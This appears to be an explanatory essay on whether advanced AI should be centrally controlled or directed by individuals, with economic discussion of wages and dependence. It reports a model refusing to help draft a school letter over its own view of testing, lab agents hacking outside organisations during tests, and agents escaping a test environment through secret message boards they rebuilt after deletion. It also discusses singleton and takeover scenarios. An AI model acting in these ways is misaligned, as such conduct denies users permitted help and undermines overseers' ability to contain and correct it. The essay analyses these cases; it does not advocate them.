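# Central or Individual Control of Advanced AI, and Whether People Would Depend on Redistribution

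## The dispute and the terms it uses

Advanced AI means AI that can do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and some aim for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Company leaders, governments and economists disagree about who should decide what such systems do. Under central control, a few companies, states or systems decide what the most capable AI does and who may use it. Under distributed control, many people each direct capable AI towards their own aims, and no single party can overrule them all. The disagreement is also about money, because AI that does most work might leave many people without wages.

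In Meta's memo *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company wanted to give everyone a superintelligence to direct "towards what they value in their own lives". By contrast, he wrote, others in the industry think superintelligence "should be directed centrally towards automating all valuable work", after which humanity "will live on a dole of its output". A dole is a payment to people without work, and the word suggests charity. Zuckerberg did not name these others, as Hoffman (2025) pointed out in *Zuckerberg's new manifesto reveals Meta's shape-shifting strategy*.

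### Three claims in one sentence

In his sentence about the dole, Zuckerberg makes separate claims about who directs AI, what they use it for, and where people's income comes from. He joins the last claim to the others with "and then", as though central direction led to full automation and full automation led to handouts.

None of these steps is automatic. A central operator could use its AI to develop new medicines without automating shops and offices. A million employers, each free to direct their own AI, could each decide to replace their staff, and most paid work would disappear without central control. Automation also doesn't determine who gets the income. People could live on taxes paid by the owners of AI, dividends from their own shares, or wages from whatever work remained. There may well be causal links between the claims. For example, a party that alone controlled the best AI would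 be in a good position to keep the proceeds. But the sentence presupposes these links, which need arguments to support them.

### What a model is and what it takes to run one

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make one. The model consists of layers of simple processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection between units. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. The first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a later stage, the developer shapes the model's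 behaviour by rewarding the outputs it wants and penalising the ones it does not. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable models of its time.

Inference is the use of a trained model. Each time someone asks a question, chips run the input through the model's weights to compute an answer. The weights are a file that anyone who has it can copy, but using it requires chips. Models that reason at length before answering need more computation for each reply. Compute is the computing capacity used for both training and inference.

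Most people use AI through a system, which combines one or more models with other software such as a chat window, web search or a filter that blocks harmful requests. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little supervision. A personal agent does this for one person over time, using their information and pursuing their goals. The company that sells a system may not have trained the model in it. For instance, a firm can sell a customer-service chatbot that runs on another firm's model.

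Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the aims it is meant to pursue. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, these may be the aims of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. An agent could therefore be well aligned with its developer but poorly aligned with its user.

### Five layers of control

A woman who owns a small hardware shop might pay a monthly fee for an AI agent that reorders stock, answers customers' emails and adjusts prices. The software firm that sells her the agent pays a frontier lab to use its model. Control over this agent can sit in five places.

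The lowest layer is chips and data centres. The shopkeeper's agent runs on machines that someone else owns, perhaps in another country. The owner can raise the price of running the agent or sell the capacity to a customer who pays more. The shopkeeper would notice only a higher fee or slower replies.

The lab holds the model's weights. While it keeps them private, she can use the model but cannot take it elsewhere, and the lab can alter or retire it. If the lab had published them, the model would have open weights, and she or a local firm could run a copy on rented hardware and change how it behaves. A developer cannot recall weights after publishing them. Private weights can also leak. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) recount in *Democratising AI* that Meta restricted the weights of LLaMA, an early language model, to researchers and others it approved case by case, and that the weights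 leaked about a week later. A developer can also copy some of a model's ability without its weights through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Access is permission to use the agent, which the shopkeeper has through her account. The software firm can close that account, the lab can cut off the software firm, and a government can forbid either of them to serve her. Open weights weaken control at this layer because a person with her own copy of a model needs no account with the lab, although she still needs chips.

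When most people talk about directing an AI, they mean giving it instructions. The shopkeeper tells the agent never to run out of white paint and to keep prices below the supermarket's. Other parties have given it instructions too. The lab shaped the model's behaviour in training, and the software firm may have added its own rules. If a paint manufacturer paid the firm a commission, the firm could tell the agent to favour that brand, and the shopkeeper might never find out.

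The last layer is ownership of the income. Suppose the agent saves her ten hours a week and sales go up. She keeps some of the gain, and some goes in fees to the software firm, the lab and the owner of the data centre. The shareholders of these companies take what is left after costs. If every hardware shop in the district rents the same agent, competition may push prices down until customers get most of the gain. We can infer very little about how the gain will be divided from the fact that she gave the agent its orders.

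People who talk about "democratising AI" often conflate different goals. Seger and colleagues found that the phrase is used to mean four things: more people using AI, more people helping to develop it, wider sharing of the profits, and a wider say in how it is governed. These goals can conflict. For example, if the public wants a dangerous tool restricted, following its wishes means that fewer people can use the tool.

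### Two cases where the layers come apart

A single public company could run one very capable AI system. Its board would control the chips, weights, access and instructions, and every adult would hold one share, which nobody could sell, and receive the same dividend. The AI would be under central direction, but "dole" would be the wrong word for what people lived on, because a dividend is income from property. Whether the shareholders had any hold over the board would depend on whether their shares carried votes that the board had to obey. Seger and colleagues give a more modest example of separating control from benefit, in which a designated user could run a risky drug-discovery system under tight restrictions while the medicines go to anyone who needs them.

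A personal agent on one company's servers separates the layers differently. The user gives the instructions, while the company holds the chips and weights and can close the account. Meta's plan largely fits this description. Zuckerberg wrote in the memo that Meta had the resources to build the "massive infrastructure" that personal superintelligence requires. In his August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, he added that users who wanted more compute would bid for it in an auction.

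Zuckerberg was more guarded about releasing model weights. In 2024 he had argued that open source would ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, compared that passage with the memo, in which he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. The two statements are compatible, since he had also said in 2024 that a large change in capabilities might make openness unsafe. But a person whose agent runs on private weights cannot move it to another host, even if she can direct it freely.

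*Mark Zuckerberg is Out of Ideas* (Karpf, 2025) argued that Meta's advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic is its behavioural data from billions of users, so a turn towards personalised AI would suit Meta commercially. This is a critic's inference about motive, not evidence that such an agent would serve its user badly, but it identifies Meta as having its own interest in what the agent learns and recommends.

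### Wages, transfers and dependence

The labour share is the part of national income paid for work rather than paid to owners of capital such as buildings, machines and software. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives a narrower version that covers only US businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of the country's output. On preliminary figures, workers in these businesses received 53.0 percent of that output as compensation in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

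Pay can rise even when the labour share falls. Over the year to that quarter, hourly compensation rose 1.0 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose 2.1 percent. The labour share also cannot show how much of its decline, if any, comes from AI. It is relevant to this dispute because it would fall a long way if AI took over most work and people found little else that others would pay them for. Most people would then need income from another source.

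Redistribution, one such source, consists of taxes and transfers that move income after someone has earned it. A monthly payment to every citizen funded by a tax on AI companies is redistribution, while a dividend on shares that a person already owns is not. However, a government that wanted everyone to own such shares might have to tax or buy out someone to provide them.

It is tempting to equate transfers with dependence and wages with independence. The sociologist Richard Emerson offered a definition that does not allow this. According to Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, one party's dependence on another rises with how much it wants something the other can provide, and falls with how easily it can get that thing elsewhere. He then treated power as the other side of dependence. If *D*<sub>ab</sub> is the dependence of A on B, and *P*<sub>ba</sub> is the power of B over A,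 then

*P*<sub>ba</sub> = *D*<sub>ab</sub>.

Emerson thought that how the two influences on dependence combine was a matter for observation, and he gave no formula for it. He applied the idea to employment, where a worker who can easily get another job depends less on the present employer. Dependence also runs in both directions. A shopkeeper who cannot open without her assistant depends on him, and he depends on her for his wage. Emerson measured one side's advantage as the difference between each side's power over the other.

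A person is economically dependent here if they need income that another party can reduce or stop and have no comparable alternative. A shop assistant in a town with one shop is dependent, as is a pensioner with no savings whose government can cut the pension. A shop assistant in a city where many shops are hiring is only slightly dependent, if at all.

Political philosophers have long treated private power, as well as state power, as a possible source of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) traces this view to the Roman republican tradition, which distinguished *imperium*, domination by the state, from *dominium*, domination by private parties. Modern writers in that tradition hold that an unchecked power to interfere with people compromises their freedom even if it is never used. On their view, people can be subject to such power even if their benefits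 have always arrived on time or their boss is kind. Labour republicans, who criticised industrial capitalism, extended the point to workers who can choose among employers but must work for one of them to live, because they own no land or tools. Philosophers still disagree about whether an economic structure can itself dominate people or only gives particular people the means to do so. Either way, a fair comparison between living on transfers and working has to consider the jobs people actually have, including insecure ones.

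### The four questions

Some people want individuals to direct AI, some want a few institutions to run it, and others would let a few companies build it under binding public rules. They disagree on four questions, and answering one does not commit a person to any particular answer on the others. For example, someone can think that publishing model weights is too dangerous and still expect there to be plenty of paid work.

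1. Who really controls an AI that an individual directs? The user's instructions may count for little if one company holds the chips, the weights and the account, or they may count for a great deal if she can easily switch to another provider.
2. Does wide access to capable AI make people safer? The same system can help an attacker and a defender. Much depends on which of them it helps more, and on whether a few guarded systems would be a greater danger than many loose ones.
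3. Could people still earn a living once AI can do most intellectual work as well as they can? This is a question about what others would still pay people to do, and at what wage.
4. Does living on transfers cost people their power? By Emerson's test the answer turns on who can stop the payments, what else the recipients could live on, and whether the payer needs anything from them in return.

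## The case for letting individuals direct AI

In his 2025 memo, Zuckerberg preferred personal AI to centrally controlled AI but gave few reasons. He explained why a year later in *The Future is for Everyone*. He starts from the fact that people disagree about what is good and concludes that everyone should have superintelligence to direct.

### From conflicting values to a balance of power

Zuckerberg argues from the history of democracies and markets that there is no objective way to decide what the best life is. A single superintelligence acting for all humanity would have to put some people's values ahead of others', so it could not be benevolent to everyone. Better engineering would not fix this, because the conflict is between people's values.

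He next argues that anyone who had the only superintelligence could win any contest they entered. If many people and organisations had one, each could resist the others, as he says competing interests already do in democracies and markets. He applies the same reasoning to the AI systems themselves. Many agents with different users, built by several labs whose models have different values, could restrain any one system that went wrong. On this view, the most dangerous thing a lab can do is train a powerful model and keep it for itself.

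The premise about values is hard to deny, but it supports less than Zuckerberg suggests. No government can satisfy everyone either, and people put up with decisions they dislike if they had a fair hearing or can vote the government out. Personal agents also don't remove the conflict. If one neighbour wants to build an extension and the other wants to keep her light, loyal agents will help each of them pursue the dispute more skilfully.

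The step about power is stronger. The operator of a single superintelligence might promise to leave people free to live as they liked, but nobody could enforce that promise if nobody else had comparable capability. This worry applies even to a kind operator, and it resembles the objection to unchecked power in republican political philosophy.

However, democracies keep order by dividing authority among offices and by relying on courts and police that can overpower any individual, not by giving every citizen equal force. Zuckerberg accepts this and expects law enforcement and the military to have more compute than private users, and sometimes better models.

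### Alignment as loyalty to the user

Labs usually train their models to refuse some requests. According to Zuckerberg, most labs treat alignment as a way of "enforcing a centralized set of values". He says a leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He wants agents to share the user's goals and values, within legal and safety limits.

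The school letter is a good example. Testing in schools is lawful, and reasonable people disagree about it. If a company's model regularly refused to help one side, the company would have an influence on public debate that no one had voted to give it.

Loyalty to the user does less for other people. A landlord's agent might search old leases for pretexts to evict tenants, and the more loyal it was, the worse the tenants would fare. Zuckerberg leaves such cases to the legal and safety limits, but if Meta writes those limits, some of Meta's values go back into the agent.

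Zuckerberg also argues that people won't trust an agent that acts against their interests, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising personal agents, "we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This doesn't follow, because users can reject an agent only for faults they notice. A shopkeeper would soon drop an agent that ordered the wrong paint, but she might spend years using one that slightly favoured a supplier who paid commission. Other faults might appear only once an agent became much more capable or got an unusual opportunity. Billions of satisfied users would be good evidence that agents handle everyday tasks well, but weak evidence about rare and serious failures.

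### Invention and automation

Zuckerberg claims that superintelligence will contribute most through invention, not automation. He reasons that a person can ask only so many questions in a day, but an AI could invent an unlimited number of valuable things for her. He adds that major advances have rarely come from established institutions alone, citing the Wright brothers, bicycle makers who believed people could fly, and Michael Faraday, a former bookbinder's apprentice who worked out how to generate electricity.

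This claim supports distributed control in a way he doesn't spell out. A central operator could automate existing work by going through a list of jobs. But inventing something for a particular person's problem requires knowing that the problem exists, and often only that person knows.

His historical examples are less clear-cut. The apprentice was Michael Faraday, who discovered in 1831 how to generate electricity with a magnet. By then he worked at the Royal Institution in London, which had first hired him in 1813 and had given him a laboratory. This is consistent with Zuckerberg's claim, because he used the word "alone". But Faraday's example supports opening good laboratories to outsiders at least as well as it supports giving everyone a laboratory.

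Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, an August 2026 column criticising the essay, noted that invention and automation go together for businesses. If an owner asks her agent for a better way to run a warehouse, it may invent one that needs no staff. Zuckerberg expects employment to grow anyway.

### Hayek on dispersed knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central economic planning gives a reason to think that individuals would often direct AI better than a central operator could. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) wrote that a planner with complete information would face only a problem of calculation, but that no planner ever has it. Much of the knowledge that matters is about particular circumstances, such as an idle machine or a ship about to sail half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and goes out of date within days.

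Statistics cannot convey this knowledge to the centre, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. So Hayek wanted decisions left to the "man on the spot". That person also needs some information about the rest of the economy, which prices provide. If a source of tin fails, the price rises and users economise, though hardly any of them know why.

A shopkeeper might know that the bridge to her street will close next month and that builders will wait a week for the right hinge. An AI that planned stock for every shop nationwide from sales figures would miss both facts, but an agent she directed could use them.

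One reply is that AI makes such knowledge much easier to collect. Hayek's planners had to work from statistics, but an AI company could learn from its users' conversations, calendars and cameras. Zuckerberg wants each agent to understand "everything you care about". Personal agents could gather in one place the knowledge that Hayek thought no central planner could have, unless something like the private mode Zuckerberg promises prevents the company from seeing it.

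Part of the argument would still hold even then. Hayek wrote of ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know", and people often find out what they want only by choosing. But he also conceded that a group of well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge. His argument is therefore a good reason to let the shopkeeper run her shop, but no reason to let her decide whether a new model is safe to release, which is largely a scientific question.

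Hayek called monopoly the "halfway house" between central planning and competition, so his essay is not a defence of one dominant supplier either. A country in which everyone rented an agent from the same company would be close to that midpoint, however freely people directed their agents.

### OpenAI's founding principle

OpenAI, now one of Meta's main rivals, started as a non-profit with much the same idea. Its launch statement said that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that as many people as possible should share in it (OpenAI, 2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) both quoted the sentence with the ending "as is possible safely". The version now on OpenAI's website ends "as possible". The shorter wording may be old, since Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quoted it six days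 after the launch.

Alexander also quoted an interview with OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The interviewer asked whether open AI would help "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that most humans are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI far more powerful than anything else would be more dangerous, because nothing could counteract it. Zuckerberg made essentially the same argument nearly eleven years later.

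Alexander replied that Altman and Musk assumed people could *use* a superhuman AI at all. He thought spreading AI widely would make sense if it improved slowly and stayed easy to control. But if it went quickly from below human ability to far above it, the most careless developer would move fastest, because that developer could download everyone else's research and skip the testing.

OpenAI's leaders soon had similar thoughts. In January 2016 its research director, Ilya Sutskever, read an article about this danger and wrote to Musk and Altman that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and Musk replied "Yup". Sutskever still favoured sharing everything in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI later published the exchange.

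Cost was another pressure, as OpenAI says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars for compute. When it had 60 research and engineering staff, OpenAI promised on its mission page to distribute the *benefits* of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, as widely as possible. A company can keep this promise while holding the chips, the weights and the accounts itself. OpenAI later kept the weights of its strongest models private.

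This history doesn't refute the 2015 principle, but the two pressures that led OpenAI to change course, the cost of compute and the fear of misuse, affect any lab that builds frontier AI, including Meta.

### Buterin on making technology spread

In his December 2025 essay *Balance of Power*, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, reached a similar position from a more general worry about governments, companies and mobs. He argued that economies of scale tend to make the strongest party even stronger. Suppose one company has twice the resources of another and grows by 12 percent a year, while the smaller one grows by 10 percent. The ratio of their resources rises from 2 to about 2.04 in the first year and keeps rising.

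Buterin thinks two things have held this tendency back. Large organisations are slow and quarrelsome, and their knowledge leaks out as staff change jobs and rivals take products apart. He expects both to weaken. Automation lets a few people run a huge organisation, and a company can now let customers use a product without letting them inspect or change it, as with a model they can reach only through an account.

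His remedy is to make technology spread, by law if necessary. He points to the European Union's rule that devices must share a common charging port, and to bans on noncompete agreements. He also suggests taxing products more heavily the more closed they are. Finally, he wants people to build tools that connect to a dominant platform without its owner's permission. For example, a rival's agent could read and answer a user's Facebook messages at her request.

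Buterin accepts that spreading capability also gives it to people who would do harm. He thinks spreading it is safe only if defences are good enough, so he wants society to invest heavily in defensive technology, such as secure software and protection against disease.

Zuckerberg's essay also supports two policies that help technology spread. He defends distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe", and he wants governments to leave open models alone. Both policies suit a company that is catching up, as Meta is in AI. Buterin's proposals would also bind Meta in social networks, where it is ahead.

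### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg writes that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer and more efficient than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money.

A simple formula of the kind economists use for contests helps to show when this is true. Let *m* be the strength of the plaintiff's case relative to the defendant's, and let *a* and *d* be the amounts of legal effort that the plaintiff and the defendant put in. The plaintiff's chance of winning is

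*ma* / (*ma* + *d*).

Suppose a tenant sues her landlord and has a case three times as strong as his, so that *m* = 3. If both sides put in equal effort, she wins 75 percent of the time. If the landlord puts in five times as much effort as she does, her chance falls to 37.5 percent. If both sides then multiply their effort by ten, her chance doesn't change, but the bill is ten times as large.

Zuckerberg's argument for fairer verdicts depends on both sides' AI lawyers putting in about the same effort, and giving both sides the same model does not ensure this. He writes, in his passage on defence against misuse, that more compute gets significantly more intelligence from the same model, and users who want extra compute will pay for it. The landlord could run his AI lawyer on a case for a week, while the tenant's free version spends a few minutes on it.

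The advantage would matter less if extra effort soon stopped helping. In a dispute about a deposit, with one lease and a dozen photographs, a very good lawyer might need only minutes to find every argument worth making. In a patent case with millions of documents, there is nearly always something more to look for. So equal access would probably level small cases the most. It could help even where a gap remained. In this model, a tenant who can now manage only a tenth of her landlord's effort has a 23 percent chance of winning, and managing a fifth would raise that to 37.5 percent.

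Litigation would not necessarily get cheaper. Two excellent lawyers would often agree on the likely verdict, which would give their clients a reason to settle early. But more people would sue if suing cost almost nothing, and each side would have a reason to answer the other's extra filings. The number of judges would stay the same unless governments paid for more. Zuckerberg predicts greater efficiency, which depends on settlements outweighing the extra cases or courts finding ways to discourage wasteful ones.

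The court example also includes a judge, who applies the same rules to both sides and can enforce a ruling, and lawyers have duties to the court as well as to their clients. Rival companies, hackers and governments often compete with no such authority over them, or with one that acts too late. The example therefore shows how equal capability can work under a strong neutral institution, but not that it would produce a fair balance on its own.

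### Opposing a monopoly and giving everyone the strongest models

Zuckerberg's argument could support the conclusion that no one should have a monopoly on superintelligence, and also the conclusion that everyone should have the strongest models. He often moves straight from one to the other by contrasting a world in which one person has superintelligence with one in which everybody does. Most realistic arrangements lie between these extremes.

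The case against a monopoly is that a sole holder might have bad aims or make mistakes, and nobody else would be strong enough to correct that holder. Someone can accept this argument and still think that most users are careless and that some capabilities are too dangerous to release. Half a dozen competing labs under effective laws might be enough to avoid a monopoly, and so might a few states that could inspect each other's systems.

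The conclusion that everyone should have the strongest models requires much more to be true. The systems must reliably do what their users ask. The many well-meaning users must be able to stop the few malicious ones before they do serious damage. And the strongest models must give people power that slightly weaker ones would not. Zuckerberg offers support for this last premise when he calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable" in the competition among labs. If he is right, people with older models would be at a real disadvantage against whoever has the newest.

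But Zuckerberg doesn't fully hold the stronger conclusion. He wants labs to give the US government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the models are released, and he accepts that this might give the government "some period of advantage". His promise to publish model weights also covers only "some" models.

Meta similarly offers wide access by most standards, but it doesn't give everyone its strongest model. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, reported that on the day of Zuckerberg's essay, Meta released an open model, Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. In October, Meta announced its two most capable models in *Muse Wonder* (2026). Developers can use one of them, also called Muse Wonder, through an interface to Meta's servers, but they don't get the weights.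 Meta limited the other, Muse Wonder Full, to subscribers to its Muse Code service, as Keverenge (2026) noted in *Meta wants Muse to keep up with ChatGPT and Gemini*.

### Can people control the systems at all?

According to Platformer, Zuckerberg treats AI safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control the systems they are building. The columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, noted that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had recently hacked outside organisations during routine security tests. OpenAI's agents had also coordinated their escape from a test environment on secret message boards, which they set up again after the company deleted them. If labs cannot reliably contain their own agents, giving people more powerful ones does not give them control over those agents. Chan and Ortutay quoted a similar objection from Anthony Aguirre,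 head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to pause advanced AI development.

Defenders can point out that these incidents happened inside labs, with systems the public could not use at the time. Restricting access didn't prevent them, and a lab with sole access to its strongest model may be slow to notice or admit a problem. This supports outside scrutiny more strongly than general release, because inspectors can examine a model without everyone having it.

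Zuckerberg's answer relies on incentives. *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, September 2026) quotes him as writing that "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them". He also said that labs face significant liability for harm and that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months to make it safe, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without waiting for its rivals. But customers mostly punish agents for failing them rather than for harming others, and liability deters less as the harm grows beyond what a company could pay.

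The most serious gap in Zuckerberg's argument is irreversible harm, because a balance of power works by letting people respond to each other, and a response can come too late. Platformer complained that his essay never explains how his approach would handle an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Zuckerberg does propose tighter control of dangerous physical materials and faster development of cures. On biological and chemical weapons, he says that society should adjust its strategy if harmful examples begin to emerge. That policy is reasonable if the first examples are small, but the first engineered pandemic might be large.

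### The charge of commercial interest

Critics also doubt Zuckerberg's motives. Platformer linked his policy proposals to Meta's business. Faster approval of data centres would help Meta sell computing capacity, and legal protection for distillation would let it learn from rivals' stronger models. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, noted that Meta praises decentralisation but is one of five companies that together own two-thirds of the world's compute. The Week's *Meta* (2026) quoted the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee, who thought Meta lacked an all-powerful closed model only because it had failed to build a competitive one.

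These are good reasons to distrust Zuckerberg's promises, but they don't show that his argument is wrong. Hayek had no commercial interest in AI, and Buterin's proposals would restrict Meta. Rival labs that warn against open models also have commercial interests.

Meta's record is more informative than its motives. In the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not (yet) for everyone*, Brendan Luyt recalled that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in poor countries as a way of giving everyone useful tools and information. Luyt judged that Facebook gained most. He also noted that United Nations investigators documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Although a social network differs from a personal AI agent, the case counts against the assumption that wide access to a powerful tool is good in itself.

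Some critics accept the case for distribution but reject Meta as the distributor. Chan and Ortutay quoted Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who agreed that open-source AI is important but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems, even open ones. He wanted as much competition as possible. Zuckerberg could partly meet this objection by letting users take their agent's memory to a competitor and letting rival agents work inside Facebook and WhatsApp, but he proposes neither in the essay.

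## The case for central control

### Who the "others in the industry" are

Zuckerberg named no one in his 2025 memo, so reporters had to guess which rivals he thought wanted central direction, full automation and a dole. Shibu (2025) gave the start-up Mechanize as an example in *Here's How Meta's AI Superintelligence Effort Is Different*, published the same day as the memo.

Mechanize fits the part about work. In *Mechanize, Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) announced a company that would make simulated workplaces, tests and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". They measured the market by what the world's workers earn, about $60 trillion a year. Six months later, in *Life after work* (2025), they predicted that wages would collapse, possibly below subsistence, while living standards rose sharply. People would live on investments, rent and government transfers.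 This is close to Zuckerberg's dole, but it includes income from property.

However, Mechanize's founders don't propose that anyone control AI centrally, and full automation doesn't require it. If Zuckerberg meant Mechanize, he was criticising a company whose first investors included Nat Friedman, who had joined Meta to help lead its superintelligence lab a month before the memo (Fortune, 2025).

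Zuckerberg's description fits OpenAI less well. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition covers what the systems could do, but not who should direct them or whether they should replace everyone. The charter also promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI's chief executive did propose in 2021 to tax companies and land and pay the proceeds to citizens, which resembles the dole. But in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wrote that it would be much better for people to hold power in a decentralised way than for a few companies to control superintelligence. Six weeks later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) rejected "entirely automating everything" and promised everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Both statements came after Zuckerberg's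 memo, so they aren't evidence of what he had heard by July 2025, but his description is a poor account of OpenAI's stated aims now.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted something like the dole without recommending it. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, quoted by societas.online, he expects AI to become so cheap and effective that "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". But in *The Adolescence of Technology* he also lists the seizure of power and the radical concentration of wealth among the dangers of AI. In written principles quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic tells its model Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even at Anthropic's request.

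Zuckerberg named nobody in his August 2026 essay either, as The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* noted. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) interpreted the essay as a challenge to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies keep their strongest models' weights private, which gives them considerable central control in practice, but neither advocates the full position Zuckerberg described. The people who openly argue for central control are mostly philosophers and safety researchers, who worry about catastrophe rather than about who does the work.

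### One decision-maker at the top

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton" in *What is a Singleton?* (2006) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its territory. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. A world government that banned certain weapons and otherwise left people alone would count, provided nobody could defy the ban.

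A singleton could solve problems that arise when no one can enforce an agreement. Two countries might each prefer that neither build a dangerous AI system, but each might build one for fear that the other will. An authority above both could stop them. Bostrom also warned that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it.

Some people expect a singleton to emerge whether or not anyone wants one, usually through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that makes the next AI more capable. Zuckerberg supposes that a self-improving system finds ways to get 100 times as much intelligence from each unit of electricity. Anyone with that system and just over 1 percent of the world's compute could then outmatch everyone else combined. His remedy is for several labs to keep pace with each other while giving most of their compute to users. If that failed, the choice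 would be between different singletons, and a planned one might be better than whichever came first.

### When one person is enough

Bostrom gave another argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We have not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

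Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium that is very hard to produce, so only states have built them. He asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have banned glass, but somebody would probably have destroyed a city first.

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate. People also have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

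Some arithmetic shows why the number of people with access matters so much. If *n* people can each use such a weapon, and each has an independent chance *p* of doing so in a given year, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a billion people have access to the weapon and one in a hundred million would use it each year. We should expect ten attacks a year, and the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. If instead only twenty organisations have access, but each is a hundred thousand times as likely to use it as the average person was, the chance of a year without an attack is 98 percent. In the first case, 99.999999 percent of people don't use the weapon in a given year, so Altman's 2015 remark that most humans are good gives no reassurance here.

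Defences could change the result, but in the first case they would have to stop 99.9 percent of attacks to reduce the expected number of successful ones to one a century. The calculation does not establish whether real AI capabilities favour attackers this strongly.

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggested that superintelligence might discover a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented. Containing it could require extreme forms of surveillance and global cooperation. They therefore thought there might be a case for paths of development that give one actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world in an emergency.

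Bostrom acknowledges that his argument is conditional. He claims only that nobody should be confident that the urn contains no black ball. His proposed remedies go beyond central control of AI and include slowing down dangerous research, much better preventive policing and stronger global governance. If the dangerous step required a rare material, a government could guard the material and let everyone keep their AI. The hypothesis supports restricting AI only where lack of knowledge is the last obstacle, or where other controls would be even more intrusive.

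### Fewer racers and fewer targets

Even without a doomsday device, competition could make developers careless. Bostrom and colleagues describe a race in which developers cut safety research, refuse to wait for tests and avoid any control method that makes their systems slower.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race to build advanced AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). The teams differ in skill, and each chooses how much safety to aim for, and more safety makes it slower. The fastest team wins, and its level of safety determines the chance that the world avoids disaster. Adding teams can increase the danger because each has more rivals to beat. Letting teams know more about one another's progress can also increase it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to drop its precautions.

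OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning in its charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This would combine two competing efforts into one, but OpenAI would first have to decide that its rival qualified for help, and it would have strong commercial reasons not to.

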